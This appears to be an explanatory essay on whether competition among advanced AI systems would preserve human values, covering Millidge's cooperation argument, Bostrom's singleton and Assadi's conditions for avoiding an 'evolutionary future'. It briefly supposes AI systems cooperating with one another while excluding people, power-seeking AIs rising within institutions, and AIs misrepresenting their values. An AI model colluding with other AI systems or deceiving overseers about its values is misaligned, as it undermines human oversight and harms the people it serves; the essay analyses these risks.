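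These losses would disappear if AI could preserve its values without error and with few resources. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives some reasons to think advanced AI might be able to. AI systems need not age or die, and they can correct errors in the information they store. If their goals drifted, it might be possible to reset them to an earlier state. But this would protect good values only if developers had first succeeded in giving them to the system.

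### Can competition produce good values?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that fierce competition need not destroy everything people value. In a December 2025 keynote, he pointed out that no single superior species of plankton has replaced all the others, even though plankton compete intensely for resources in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere.

When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares it to politics, where weaker parties form a coalition against a leader who is growing too powerful. Organisms also have limited energy, so a species that uses more of it on one ability has less for others. Many kinds of AI might survive for similar reasons, even if one was more capable than any other.

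Millidge also argues that human kindness came from competition, partly through the group selection that Hendrycks discusses. Affection helps people keep their allies, and anger makes them punish cheats. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as duty and justice, which help large numbers of strangers cooperate. He thinks that liberalism spread partly because it let people with different beliefs work together, and that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

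He expects competing AI systems to develop something similar only if they have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated, and can communicate. Their ability to calculate must also be limited, because a system that could always work out the best moment to betray a partner would have no use for a general rule against stealing.

A simple game shows why equal power matters. Two agents get 2 points each in every round if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. An agent that betrays a cooperating partner gets 3 points once, after which neither cooperates again. Cooperating gives an agent at least as many points overall as betrayal if the chance of another round is at least 50%. But if the weaker agent has so little to offer that cooperation gives the stronger one only 1.1 points a round, that chance must be at least 95%. If cooperation gives the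 stronger agent 1 point or less, it gets more by betraying, however likely another round is.

AI systems might cooperate with each other much better than people do. Millidge suggests that they could share their internal states directly, remember a betrayal for decades and inspect one another for signs of deceit. Some might even merge, as single cells once combined into animals, though the resulting "super-mind" would need goals that made its members want to join. But AI systems could do all this without cooperating with people, who could not communicate as quickly or contribute as much.

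Several people raised this objection in the online discussion of Millidge's talk. One said that corporations make agreements and protect their reputations, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished friendship from cooperation for advantage, in which an agent will turn on its partner when the advantage ends. A third pointed to how people have treated other species. Someone who appears to be Millidge conceded in a reply that cooperation need not involve people or lead to values that people think good.

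Millidge's talk is therefore better evidence that a competitive world would contain cooperation than that it would be good for people. Farm animals that people breed and slaughter, for example, gained little from the evolution of human friendship. Millidge suggests aligning as many AI systems as possible, so that they have overlapping values and strong reasons to unite against a dangerous minority. This could protect people as long as the aligned systems remained the majority. He also hopes that devices connecting brains to computers will let people take part in AI society, but a faster connection would help only if people had something to contribute.

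### A single power to direct evolution

If competition may not preserve what people value, someone might have to restrain it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom challenged the view that evolution tends towards better forms of life. He described scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. In one extreme case that Assadi credits to Bostrom, digital minds lose the capacity for consciousness because it does not help them compete.

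Bostrom thought there was no strong reason to believe either that evolution would take this course or that it would not. If it would, he argued, people could avoid disaster in the long run only by taking control of their own evolution. This would require a "singleton", his term for a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A world government is one example, but the definition also fits a single AI system that nobody could resist.

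The singleton would change which forms of life succeed. Bostrom describes this as modifying their fitness function. In the example of actors that grow at 9% or 10% a year, the singleton could tax the faster growers about 0.9% of their wealth each year. Their growth would fall to 9%, and everyone's share of the wealth would stay the same. The faster growers would not have to change their values. But the tax would fail if they could hide their wealth or move it out of reach, so the singleton would need power over everyone.

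### Three conditions, any of which might be enough

Assadi considers a wider range of solutions. He worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though such a future need not be bad. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. But early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen farming if they could have decided together.

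He argues that people could in principle avoid an evolutionary future if they had a world government, strong coordination between many independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. No state has yet ruled the world, but human societies have grown from bands of foragers to modern superpowers, and the trend might continue until one state governs everyone. Existing international bodies mostly have to rely on incentives such as aid and access to markets, because they cannot use force against a country that defies them.

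Conquest is another route. Assadi estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world's economic output from about 1% to about 15%. If AI produced a similar acceleration in a country that already had 15%, he suggests, that country might reach 95% and be able to conquer the rest of the world. This would be less likely if several countries accelerated at about the same time, or if a poor country could still deter a rich one with nuclear weapons.

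Independent powers might restrain one another by agreement. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated successfully to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

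Agreements about AI would have to offset much larger gains from cheating, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 does not even limit how fast they develop AI. Assadi discusses technologies that could help. Countries might deposit money they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. AI systems might share their code to prove they will keep their promises, though he doubts that anyone could tell from the code of a system like today's what it will do.

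A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it can be to trust shared machinery. Contestants had to write software that appeared to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could make an object containing very little nuclear material pass as a weapon, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

The third condition, a strong enough defence, would let a community live as it liked while its rivals grew, without any need for agreement. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by sea. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so that none can affect another. But a community has to survive until it is safe, and Assadi is unsure whether people would sacrifice present consumption for benefits that far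 in the future.

He turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

If these probabilities were 70%, 60% and 60%, the bound would be about 25%. For it to fall below 5% with equal probabilities at each step, each condition would need more than a 63% chance of being met. The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if none of the conditions is met, and that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first. Assadi does not propose numbers of his own, but uses the formula to show that dismissing the danger requires confident beliefs about the distant future.

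The result is a lower bound because meeting a condition does not guarantee success. A world government might never use its power to restrain competition, or might fall apart. Even if it lasted a million years, competition between its successors could shape nearly everything that followed.

### The danger of ending competition

A power able to stop every competitor could also suppress every opponent. Anyone planning a coup would have a strong reason to seize it, and its victims could not flee to another country or ask one for help. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a global totalitarian state could stagnate "without falling behind", because it would have no rivals. Stagnation might even make it more stable. Robin Hanson has raised the related concern that institutions decay when they face no competition.

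How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting to restrain competition depends on how much competition would destroy. Suppose unrestrained competition would lose 20% of the future's value, as the commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed, and that a world authority would either prevent the whole loss or become a permanent tyranny worth nothing. Creating the authority would then be worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny were below 20%, or below 10% if the tyranny would be as bad as a good future would be good. Someone who expected competition to destroy nearly everything could reasonably accept a much larger risk.

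Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locust-like values, but he finds the necessary measures frightening. An authority might have to limit reproduction, space colonisation or military power, and stop potential rivals before they became strong. It might also have to prevent competition inside its own institutions, where officials or AI systems that sought power could rise above those that did not. He worries that such control would end learning and experimentation along with dangerous competition.

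An authority would need less power to enforce a narrower rule. If locusts are the main problem, it could forbid people to create them and leave other actors free to compete. It would still need a way to recognise locusts, which could claim to have better values than they do. Limits on conduct, such as how quickly anyone may claim new territory, would be easier to check than limits on what actors value, but they would also restrict actors with good intentions.

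Assadi suggests that agreements between independent powers may be a more promising goal than a world government. If several powers had to approve any use of force, no single ruler could easily turn the system against everyone else. But one member could protect a dangerous project by withholding its approval. A majority vote would remove that veto, though it would also let a majority oppress the rest.

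He also doubts that anyone can do much about the problem. Competition is most worrying if deliberate decisions have little effect on history, but in that case a deliberate attempt to restrain it will probably have little effect too. This objection is weaker if AI gives people far better ways to enforce agreements than they have ever had, although these would also be better tools for a tyrant.

Some kinds of selection are slow, which is a reason not to create such a power in a hurry. In the growth example, an actor lost only 9% of its relative size after ten years at the lower rate, whereas it could lose everything under a permanent tyranny. But waiting isn't always safe. Assadi points out that competition can change what actors value, so people who postpone the choice may leave it to successors who want something different. Some steps would also be irreversible, such as launching self-copying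 probes at close to the speed of light, since nothing sent later could easily catch them. The case for early agreement is strongest for these steps, and rivals could agree to delay them without giving anyone the power to run the world.
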